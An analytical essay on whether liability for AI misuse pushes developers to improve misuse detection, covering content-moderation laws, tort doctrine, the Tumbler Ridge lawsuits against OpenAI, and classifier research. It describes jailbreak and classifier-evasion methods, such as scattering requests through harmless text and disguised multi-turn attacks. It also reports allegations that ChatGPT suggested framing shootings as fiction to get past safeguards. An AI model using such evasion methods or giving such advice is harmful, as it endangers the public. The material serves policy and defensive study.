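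A second method estimated the national effect by comparing Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mixture of 21 other countries that matched Germany's earlier record of hate crime. After the law, the real Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the mixture. This comparison is less reliable than the local one, because anything else that changed in Germany at the time could have affected the result.

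These are the best results for any of the rules, but they show that harm fell, which could happen even if moderation became less accurate. A platform that deleted every angry post about refugees would also have reduced the toxicity score. There are some signs that platforms did not do this. The number of tweets about refugees did not drop, users did not talk more about censorship, and the platforms covered by the law gained 8.1 percent more users relative to other sites and countries. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* (2019) similarly found no flood of takedown requests and concluded that the law's early effects were neither as good as its supporters had hoped nor as bad as its critics had feared.

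But Jiménez Durán and colleagues acknowledge that lost freedom of speech is harder to measure than hate crime. Their data would not include lawful posts that nervous reviewers deleted or that people decided not to write. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) accept that removals may distort debate and argue for clear, narrow rules that follow existing law.

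### Appeals and error rates in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act addresses several of these weaknesses. A host loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. It doesn't lose protection just for searching for such content voluntarily, so the Act avoids the penalty Prodigy faced. Platforms must also give users reasons for removing their posts, and all but the smallest must let them appeal. The largest platforms have to assess and reduce wider risks from their services, and fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

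Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Google now issues twice-yearly reports under the Act that cover YouTube, Search and its other large services. A similar requirement for British banks would fill the gap in the evidence on scam refunds. However, a platform that calculates its own error rate also decides what to count as an error, and a measure based on appeals leaves out users who never appeal.

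It is difficult to tell whether the Act has made moderation more accurate. It applies throughout the EU, so researchers have no unaffected member state for comparison, and the largest platforms already had extensive moderation systems when it took effect.

### How well the pattern holds

Experience with copyright law and FOSTA, the 2018 US sex-trafficking law, supports the idea that liability leads platforms to detect violations when the target is well defined and to remove material on suspicion when it is vague. YouTube built a system that compares uploaded videos with reference files from copyright holders. Craigslist, which could not tell from an advertisement whether someone was being coerced, closed its personals section after FOSTA passed.

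The two cases differ in other ways that could explain the results. YouTube earned money from user videos and would have destroyed its business by refusing them, while Craigslist gave up a free service. Copyright owners also supplied the reference files and had the money to sue, whereas trafficking victims had no such files to supply and no money to sue. A profitable platform under FOSTA might have tried harder to separate lawful advertisements from criminal ones.

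NetzDG is the main exception. Whether an insult to refugees is a crime depends on context and on details of German law, yet platforms did not respond by closing political discussions. The design of the penalty probably helped, because a platform had to judge only the posts that users reported and could make some mistakes without a fine. Platforms also had millions of users to lose. FOSTA, by contrast, threatened lawsuits and prison and gave platforms no procedure they could follow to protect themselves.

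Whether a platform can build an accurate detector seems to depend on how clearly the detector's target is defined. The number of lawful posts the platform removes also depends on how much it earns from them and whether the law punishes individual mistakes. With only a handful of rules to compare, nobody can separate the effects of these factors with much confidence.

### Which kinds of AI misuse have a clear target

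Some AI misuse can be detected the way a copied song can, by matching it against known examples. A developer can compare an uploaded picture with a database of known child abuse images, or a genetic sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. It can also check whether a new customer is using the same payment card as a fraudster it has already banned. Liability for failing to make such comparisons would give developers a reason to build better matching and would seldom harm honest users.

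Matching content against reference files works less well on what a model produces, because a new piece of malware or a new fake image has no reference file. A criminal can also rephrase a request completely and still get the same help, whereas someone disguising a song has to keep it recognisable to listeners.

A few requests seek content so dangerous that the user's purpose hardly matters. Almost nobody has a lawful need for a chatbot's complete instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer can refuse everyone who asks with little harm to legitimate users, so pressure to remove content on suspicion does less damage. Borderline requests are harder to judge, because a student's question about pesticides may overlap with a poisoner's.

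Most fraud is hard to identify from the request alone, because honest users and fraudsters can ask for the same bank message. Requests to clone a voice or write a persuasive investment pitch raise the same problem. Strict liability for each missed fraud would put AI developers in a position closer to Craigslist's than to YouTube's, except that many of the developers' honest customers pay.

Hacking falls between the two, because the same test of a computer system is legal with the owner's permission and usually a crime without it. A developer cannot tell from the request whether the customer has permission, but it can ask for proof. For example, it could require the customer to place a code on the server before a model will attack it, which only someone who controls the server should be able to do. Software could then check for the code instead of having to judge the customer's intent, much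 as it can identify a song by comparing it with a reference file. This would not catch a criminal who splits an attack into ordinary programming questions, and there is no equivalent test for someone who wants help wording an email.

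## Whether AI misuse losses can be traced to a developer

A loss from AI misuse, unlike a fraudulent card payment, rarely shows which company's service the wrongdoer used. To win compensation, a victim normally has to show that the wrongdoer used AI, which model he used, that the model contributed to the loss, and that the developer should have stopped him. The more likely victims are to fail at any of these steps, the smaller the share of losses that developers expect to pay.

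### From the victim to the developer

The woman who lost $5,000 still has the fraudster's message, but nothing in it shows whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even if the woman suspects a chatbot, several companies offer one that could have written the message, and she generally can't demand their records without first suing one of them.

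A hacking victim may have better evidence, because intruders leave traces on the victim's computers. For example, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos could say that a model had guided the attackers in a water facility attack that senators heard about in September 2026. To connect such an attack to a developer, an investigator would need the attackers' software or account details. If the attackers used a hosted model, the host's logs might contain the facility's network addresses, but the investigator would have to know which host to ask.

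The facility would then have to prove uplift, the extra harm that the model made possible. Free software has been able to guess passwords for decades, so the model's 2,800 attacks on login credentials would show little uplift by themselves. The facility would have a stronger claim if the attackers had lacked the specialist knowledge needed to get into industrial control equipment.

Under a negligence rule, the facility would also have to show that a careful developer would have stopped the attack. It could argue that thousands of login attempts against a water facility look suspicious, and that the developer could have asked its customer to prove it controlled the computers. The developer might reply that security testers make similar requests, or that the attackers had spread their work over many accounts. Strict liability would remove this dispute over the developer's care, but the earlier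 disputes would remain.

### Uplift and the standard of proof

The legal scholar Bryan Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that a victim must show it is more than 50 percent likely that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. That standard works badly when a model makes a crime more successful but isn't essential to it.

Suppose a fraudster would have deceived 20 people with messages he wrote himself, but deceives 30 with a model's help, and each victim loses $5,000. The model caused ten of the losses, but nobody can tell which ten. Each victim has a one in three chance of being among them, so on this evidence all 30 would lose their cases. The developer would pay nothing, although its model caused $50,000 of losses. If the model had instead raised the number of victims from 20 to 50, each victim's chance would be 60 percent and all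 50 could win. If they did, the developer would owe $250,000 for a model that caused $150,000 of losses.

A court could avoid both errors by awarding each victim a fraction of her loss. In the case with 30 victims, awards of a third of each $5,000 loss would total exactly $50,000. But the court would need to know how many people the fraudster would have deceived on his own, which is hard to establish even if he cooperates fully.

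If he could have gotten equally good messages from another company's chatbot, the developer can also argue that refusing him would not have prevented the losses. Every developer could make the same argument, and if courts accepted it, none of them would pay.

### How much of the loss reaches the developer

Suppose victims can trace 40 percent of misuse losses to a developer's model, half of the traced losses lead to liability, and courts award half of the damages in those cases. The figures are invented, and 40 percent is probably generous for fraud. The developer's borne share is

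0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

In the earlier model of detection spending, a developer whose users cause $100 million of losses a year spends nothing on detection unless it bears more than 20 percent of those losses. If it bears 10 percent, it pays victims $10 million a year and catches no more misuse than it would with no liability.

| Losses traced | Traced losses that lead to liability | Damages awarded | Borne share | Detection spending ($m) | Remaining losses ($m) |
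|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 0 | 100 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 4 | 80 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 34% | 11 | 58 |

Even with perfect tracing, the developer would spend only about $4 million if courts still rejected half the claims and awarded half the damages. Moderate success at every stage would lead it to spend more.

Paying for 10 percent of misuse losses could still matter if the developer has other reasons to catch misuse. Suppose scandals and lost customers already cost it the equivalent of 15 percent of those losses. In this example, that isn't enough to make any detection worth paying for, but liability would raise the total to 25 percent.

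The chance of tracing a loss to a developer also varies widely by crime. Police investigate a mass shooting thoroughly and are likely to examine the killer's online accounts, but they may do very little about a $5,000 fraud. A developer that expects to pay for much of the violence its users commit but almost none of the fraud has a reason to improve its detection of violent plans but little reason to improve its fraud classifier.

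### Duty to third parties and intervening crimes

American tort law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who never dealt with it. But a company usually has no duty to stop someone else from causing harm. Choi gives two exceptions: when the company has a relationship with the wrongdoer, such as custody, and when it actively increased the danger. A fraud victim would argue that the developer increased the danger by supplying the fraudulent message, while the developer would say that it only failed to stop a criminal.

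Courts also often dismiss negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is all the woman in the example suffered. Choi notes that a minority of courts allow such claims if they can limit them in an identifiable way. In most courts, her claim could fail even if she had a signed confession from the fraudster and a complete record of his conversations with the chatbot.

Even if the developer owes a duty, it can argue that the user's crime broke the link between the developer's conduct and the loss. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to accept this defence only if the crime was unforeseeable. Developers have weakened the defence by publicly acknowledging that people may misuse their models. But courts can interpret foreseeability flexibly, and some have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability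 would be socially undesirable or hard to administer. States may disagree about AI developers' liability, as they do about gun manufacturers'.

### Products and Section 230

If a model is a product, victims can sue over a defective design. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was that it is one only if it is part of a physical object. Choi adds that an AI system may look more like a service when the company's staff manage it continually. Even so, plaintiffs now often claim that chatbots are defective products. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University School of Law rejects that approach and sees the lawsuits as an attempt to regulate speech, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

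Section 230 covers what other people post. Choi reports substantial doubts that it protects a chatbot's answers, because they come from the developer's own system. A developer would have a better argument for protection when its model only translated or tidied up a message the user had written.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in a social media case that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from lawsuits. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, objects that the law was mainly useful for ending weak cases early. If developers cannot use it that way, they may have to pay for long lawsuits they eventually win. That cost would give them some reason to prevent misuse, but it would depend on how often people sue, not on how well the developers' detection works.

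### Rulings on generated text and AI agents

Courts have so far decided mainly preliminary questions about AI developers' liability. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google over false statements its AI generated, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A Munich court went further. It treated Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, as Google's own content and temporarily barred the company from repeating false claims about two publishers, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims In Its AI Overviews* (2026).

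Both cases help victims argue that a developer is responsible for what its model writes. But both concern statements that Google's systems generated, with no criminal involved, so they leave open whether a developer is still responsible when someone uses its model's output to commit a crime.

The Ninth Circuit held that under the federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" of a computer, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law* (2026), which adds that the hard part is deciding which person. When a criminal orders an attack, the obvious candidate is the criminal, so the ruling gives victims little help in a claim against the developer.

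### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The largest group of misuse cases concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived there. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it had not identified credible or imminent planning, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026). She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

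On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, and ten days later OpenAI confirmed that it had previously flagged and banned her account, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

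The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March. In April the law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco, with claims including negligence, wrongful death, product liability, and aiding and abetting. Thirty students, teachers and other people who had been at the school sued on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's government filed its own suit later that month. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

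The plaintiffs mainly claim that OpenAI should have warned the police, and that ChatGPT was a defective product that encouraged Van Rootselaar's violent thoughts instead of challenging them. OpenAI accepts some of the facts behind the first claim, but the court has not tested the plaintiffs' allegations.

| | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Its systems detected the account in June 2025 | The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
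| Review | It decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling police | Safety staff found a credible threat and urged managers to tell police |
| Decision | It banned the account and told nobody | Executives overruled the safety staff to protect the company's image |
| Second account | It learned of the account only after the shooting | The same conversations continued and OpenAI again did nothing |

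The most serious dispute is about who made the decision. The September plaintiffs allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone who reported to him, overruled the safety team, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, approved it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Bond that public relations played no role and that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part. Altman has apologised to the community for not alerting the police about the banned account.

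### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. It said that much of the evidence about what caused the shooting is there, as are the police, mental health providers and school officials who would be witnesses (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also warned that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families might recover little more than funeral costs (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The choice of court could therefore change how much of the losses OpenAI pays, even if the judges in both places agreed about what it did wrong.

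In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The free speech argument applies more directly to what ChatGPT said to Van Rootselaar than to the company's failure to call the police.

The argument about duty depends partly on a comparison with therapists. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He says that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The comparison would not help most fraud victims, because a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a batch of messages is not confiding in it.

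Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs must show that a warning would have made a difference. British Columbia claims that one phone call could have prevented the shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). But the call would have come eight months before the attack, and it would have worked only if the police had found a reason to act and kept the shooter away from guns. The plaintiffs can win on this point without proving that ChatGPT made her more dangerous, though whether it did matters a great deal to the claim that ChatGPT was defective.

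### Access to the conversations

The evidence of uplift is mostly in the chat logs, which OpenAI refused to give to the British Columbia government. OpenAI also went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

On 3 December, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the logs filed in the lawsuits made public five days later, except for conversations about making explosives and other weapons. OpenAI had cited a federal law against disclosing users' electronic communications, but Corley found the company had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. The ruling is useful to later victims because the same argument could have kept other chat logs out of public view.

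The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones articles, one of which relied on unnamed sources. The articles report that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device and suggested she could get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional. If the logs contain these exchanges, the plaintiffs will have some evidence of uplift, though they would still have to connect the advice to the deaths.

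These victims had advantages that few others will have. The killer's name was public, OpenAI had flagged her account, and a provincial government joined the litigation. Opening the records still required a court order, and a fraud victim would not know to ask for such records.

### OpenAI's new rules on telling the police

OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police soon after the shooting. In a letter to Canada's AI minister in late February, OpenAI said it had changed them to allow for users who may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, then asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI's *Our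 commitment to community safety* describes a further stage for serious cases, in which investigators use structured criteria to assess the risk, with help from mental health and behavioural experts.

The letter came before the March lawsuit, so public anger and government pressure may explain the change just as well as liability does. But OpenAI could already have expected to be sued, and the sources of pressure are hard to separate.

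The new criteria change what happens after detection. OpenAI's classifier had already found the first account, and a better classifier would not have helped unless the company had also told the police. OpenAI did fail to detect the second account. To catch such accounts, a developer would need to monitor across accounts for banned users who return with a new email address.

### Whether the case rewards or penalises detection

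The effect on other developers depends on why OpenAI wins or loses. If it loses because its staff knew about the threat, a company that never examined its users' conversations would have been safer in court. If it loses because any careful developer would have found and reported the account, a company that didn't look would be liable too, and both would have a reason to improve detection. If the court decides there is no duty to warn, that ruling would neither reward nor penalise detection.

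A ruling that bases liability on what a developer knew could also make developers report far too many people. Suppose a developer flags 1,000 accounts a year for violence, and one of those users will commit an attack that causes $100 million in damage. If the developer bans all 1,000 and tells nobody, it risks a $100 million judgment. Reporting them all might cost $1 million in staff time, and police would receive 999 reports about people who weren't planning an attack. If the developer stopped scanning, it would avoid both the risk of a judgment and the $1 million expense.

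Customers may object to the reporting. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might pass threats to the police. A developer that scans less could attract some of these users.

A stalking lawsuit raises the same difficulty. Edelson PC represents a woman who says ChatGPT helped her former partner write fake psychological reports to humiliate her. She alleges that OpenAI's safety system had flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer restored his account. The flag helps her case by suggesting that OpenAI had a warning about him, though not about stalking.

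Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that he wants laws requiring AI companies to report threats. A reporting law would remove the choice OpenAI faced in June 2025. But unless it also required companies to look for threats, it would penalise detection in the same way as a ruling that bases liability on what a company knew.

### Logging duties and presumptions of fault

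Lawmakers could make losses easier to trace by requiring developers and hosts to keep conversations for a fixed period. A victim could then give a court the scam message she received, and the court could ask every large host to search for it. The search would work well if the fraudster copied the chatbot's text unchanged, less well if he edited it, and hardly at all if he read it aloud over the phone.

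Courts can already order disclosure on a large scale. In January 2026 a federal judge made OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, according to Edelson PC. But anonymised samples wouldn't identify a particular fraudster, and a rule requiring logs that did would make companies store the private conversations of millions of honest people, which would attract hackers. Companies could reduce that risk by storing a numerical fingerprint of each answer instead of its text, but a fingerprint would show much less about what the fraudster had asked for.

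Logging would help only with the tracing stage. If it raised the share of losses that victims could trace from 40 to 80 percent, the share the developer pays would rise from 10 to 20 percent. In the example, that is still too little to make the developer fund detection.

Once a victim had traced a loss to a model, a presumption of fault would require the developer to pay unless it could show that it had taken reasonable care. If this raised the proportion of traced losses that led to liability from 50 to 90 percent, the developer would bear 18 percent of misuse losses without better logging and 36 percent with it. At 36 percent, it would spend $12 million on detection and the remaining losses would fall to $56 million.

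A narrower version would apply the presumption only to developers that failed to keep the required records. Deleting logs would then make a company easier to sue. The company with the records would have to explain what happened, just as American banks had to prove that a customer was lying about a cash withdrawal. But the presumption would not help a victim who didn't know which company to sue.

### Compensation funds and usage levies

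A compensation fund could pay victims without making them identify the model. Choi notes that legislatures have created no-fault schemes before to speed up payments to eligible claimants. The woman in the example might only have to show that a fraudster deceived her and probably used AI.

The fund's staff would also see patterns that individual victims cannot. If 300 people submitted nearly identical messages, the staff could ask every host to search for the text. When they found the source, the fund could recover the money from the developer, much as a British bank recovers half of a refund from the bank that held the fraudster's account.

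A fund paid for by developers would have to decide which losses to cover. If it covered every scam that "probably used AI", it could end up covering almost all of them as fraudsters come to use AI for most of their writing, and developers would pay for crimes that their models hardly affected. Requiring proof that a model substantially helped the crime would prevent this, but it would bring back the difficulty of proof that made lawsuits fail.

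A levy on developers could finance the fund, with each company paying according to how much people use its models. Suppose the levy raises $100 million a year, enough to cover all misuse losses, and a developer with 20 percent of the market pays $20 million. If that developer then prevents $10 million of losses, the total levy falls to $90 million, but its own payment falls by only $2 million. It bears only its market share of any loss it fails to prevent, so in the spending example it would pay for no detection. Smaller developers would have even less reason to improve detection.

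The levy could encourage detection if its rate depended on how well each developer detected misuse. Auditors could send every developer the same disguised requests for help with fraud and charge more to those whose models helped more often. They would have to include honest requests as well, or a developer could get the lowest rate by refusing everybody. Developers could then gain from better detection without anyone having to trace losses to them.

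The tests would have to stay secret and change often, or a developer could train its classifier to recognise them. They would also measure some kinds of detection better than others. An auditor can easily check whether a model writes a fake bank message, but testing whether the developer's monitoring could catch an established fraud ring would take months of realistic activity across many accounts.

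## Whether more money would improve AI misuse detection

Making developers pay for misuse losses can improve detection only if spending more helps them catch more misuse. Spending has clearly helped against requests for dangerous knowledge, where Anthropic now screens conversations cheaply and refuses few of them. Fraud is harder to detect because, even with more reviewers and computers, a developer can't see what a customer plans to do with an ordinary message or what he did with it afterwards.

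### From a request to a ban

A developer that hosts its own model has several chances to stop someone who misuses it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers alongside it, and looking for misuse afterwards.

Suppose the fraudster asks for a message from a bank's security team. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down requests that look like fraud. If it starts to answer, a misuse classifier can score the conversation as the model writes and cut the answer off. Running a second large model over every conversation would be expensive, so some developers begin with a probe, a small classifier that works on numbers the main model has already computed. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each number by a weight learnt from past examples and adds up the results, which takes almost no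 extra computing. Only conversations with suspicious scores go to a larger and more accurate classifier.

Monitoring whole accounts lets a developer combine weak signals. Suppose a classifier flags only one in five of a fraudster's requests and wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000. If every customer sends 20 requests and the developer reviews accounts with at least two flags, it will review 93 percent of the fraudsters and only about one in 5,000 honest customers. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. A company that writes sample scam messages to train office staff, for example, might set off the classifier every time.

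Human reviewers then look at the flagged accounts. In serious cases, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators study what the user was doing, try to identify him, ban his accounts and use what they learn to improve the company's defences. Some of their leads come from outside partners and public sources. A ban does little to stop a criminal who can open another account, so developers also refer some cases to the authorities. In the second half of 2025, for example, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States.

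### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons requests

The most detailed results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's first system. Its classifiers learnt from examples based on a "constitution", a written description of allowed and forbidden content. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

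A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions. The oldest checked requests and answers separately, and attackers could bypass it by scattering a request through harmless text or getting the model to disguise its answer. The newer versions score each answer together with the request that produced it.

Anthropic offered testers rewards for finding a single method to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers called a method a high-risk weakness if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

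| Version | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Requests refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

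In the newest version, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this version and found no method that worked on all eight questions. If the oldest version added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model, as Anthropic's first system did, the newest would add less than 1 percent, so a developer would hardly need the threat of damages to pay for it.

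The saving is better established than the gain in security. Testers found only one weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest version's rate, they would have found three or four, so the difference could be partly luck. Experts working outside the reward scheme with automated tools did find methods that worked on all the questions against the version with two classifiers. But evading the classifiers can make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to a test of advanced science questions, Claude's score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other.

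### Google DeepMind and OpenAI on hacking

Hacking requests are harder to classify because security staff and criminals ask similar questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested several probes for Google DeepMind. They also tested a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written instructions to act as the classifier. The table shows the probe they selected for further work.

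| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged an ordinary coding request | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged a harmless security question | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed a plain request for help with an attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed an attack that built up over several messages | 26% | 14% |
| Missed an attack that another AI model had disguised | 42% | 21% |

Both classifiers were much more likely to flag a harmless question about security than an ordinary coding request. One such question asked how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A student might ask this, though the answer might also be useful to a criminal.

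The two methods worked best together. When the researchers sent only the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total, to Flash, the overall error was slightly lower than with Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is again more certain than the improvement in accuracy. Google has since added probes that detect cyberattacks to its public Gemini services, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

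OpenAI has concentrated on the model's own refusals. In the company's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but criminals can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts would also give account monitoring more to detect, which is one reason to have several layers of safeguards. OpenAI says it now applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and has improved how its safeguards handle evidence from several conversations.

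*Path to Astra* gives no false-positive rate for these safeguards, but OpenAI says it expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, including for people defending computer systems.

### The rarity of misuse

As with card fraud, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of every 10 million requests are misuses, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest requests. It will flag 95 misuses and about 10,000 honest requests. If a person reviews every flag at $2 each, the developer spends about $20,000, or about $210 for each misuse it catches.

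| Misuse caught | Honest requests flagged | True flags | False flags | Review cost per misuse caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 100,000 | $2,100 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | $210 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | $200 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | $23 |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold reduces the cost per criminal caught almost tenfold, while catching almost all of the remaining misuse barely changes it. A developer that wants to catch more criminals for the same money should therefore usually try to reduce false positives.

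Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave ten times as much weight to the false-positive rate on ordinary requests as to the rate of missed attacks. This partly reflects how rare attacks are, and doesn't necessarily mean they put convenience ahead of safety. In the example, one percentage point of false positives is 100,000 requests, while one percentage point of missed attacks is a single request. With these weights, one missed attack would count as much as 10,000 false alarms.

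At $210 per misuse caught, review could be worthwhile for a developer that bears only a small share of the losses. If each misuse caught would otherwise have cost a victim $5,000, the developer would need to bear more than about 4 percent of the losses. But many requests for scam messages never lead to a loss. If only one in ten did, the developer would need to bear more than 40 percent.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they recognise 90 percent of the misuses they see and mistake 5 percent of the honest requests for misuse. They would identify about 86 misuses and mistake 500 honest requests for misuse, or roughly six mistakes for every misuse identified. Hiring twice as many equally good reviewers would clear the queue faster but would not change that ratio.

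A developer can avoid the wages by having the classifier block requests automatically, as Anthropic's does for weapons. In the example, automatic blocking would stop 10,000 honest requests to prevent 95 misuses. That might be acceptable for requests about biological weapons but harder to justify for messages about bank accounts.

### Staff, computing and testing

Extra money would help most with investigation. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these from a larger group of banned accounts because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly. More investigators could probably have learnt something from the rest, including how to recognise the same people when they came back.

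More money could also speed up detection. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals stole a company's access key, a code that lets software use an AI model on the company's account. An attacker used the key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain. A larger team might have noticed sooner. But at another company, the same group took only hours to go from first access to bulk theft, so even a review the next morning would have been too late for that victim.

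Testing is cheap compared with developing a leading model. Even at $100 an hour, the 1,736 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's newest classifier system would cost less than $200,000. Outside testing can also produce results quickly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. Four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio told OpenAI that an early variant rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests when the separate classifiers were off. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, and released the model on 17 November. With every safeguard on, the system had refused the requests throughout, so the classifiers had been compensating for a weakness in the model's training.

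Computing power is a less important constraint. When Google DeepMind used its Gemini 2.5 models as classifiers, Pro had a slightly higher overall error than the cheaper Flash. Kramár and colleagues also found that training a probe on very long documents cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. A better design that used only short documents did almost as well, with an overall error of 2.5 percent instead of 2.4 percent. The research behind that design also cost money, but other developers can now copy it for very little.

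Both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's results concern areas where experts can write down which requests are dangerous. They are weak evidence about fraud, because labelling more scam messages wouldn't help a classifier tell honest customers from fraudsters who send the same request.

### What a developer cannot see

Asking customers for more information can help with some dual-use requests, which have both lawful and criminal uses. OpenAI gives selected testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and plans to extend that access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Checking a security firm's identity costs money, so a richer or more motivated developer could do more of these checks. It would be much less practical to make every customer who wants help with an email prove that they are honest.

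Criminals can also split their work across developers so that none sees enough to recognise it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people OpenAI investigates seldom stick to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. OpenAI's 2025 report of the same title describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other models that generate video. A company asked to write a video description may not know how someone will use the video. Developers could pool their evidence, but rival companies would have to agree to share information about their customers.

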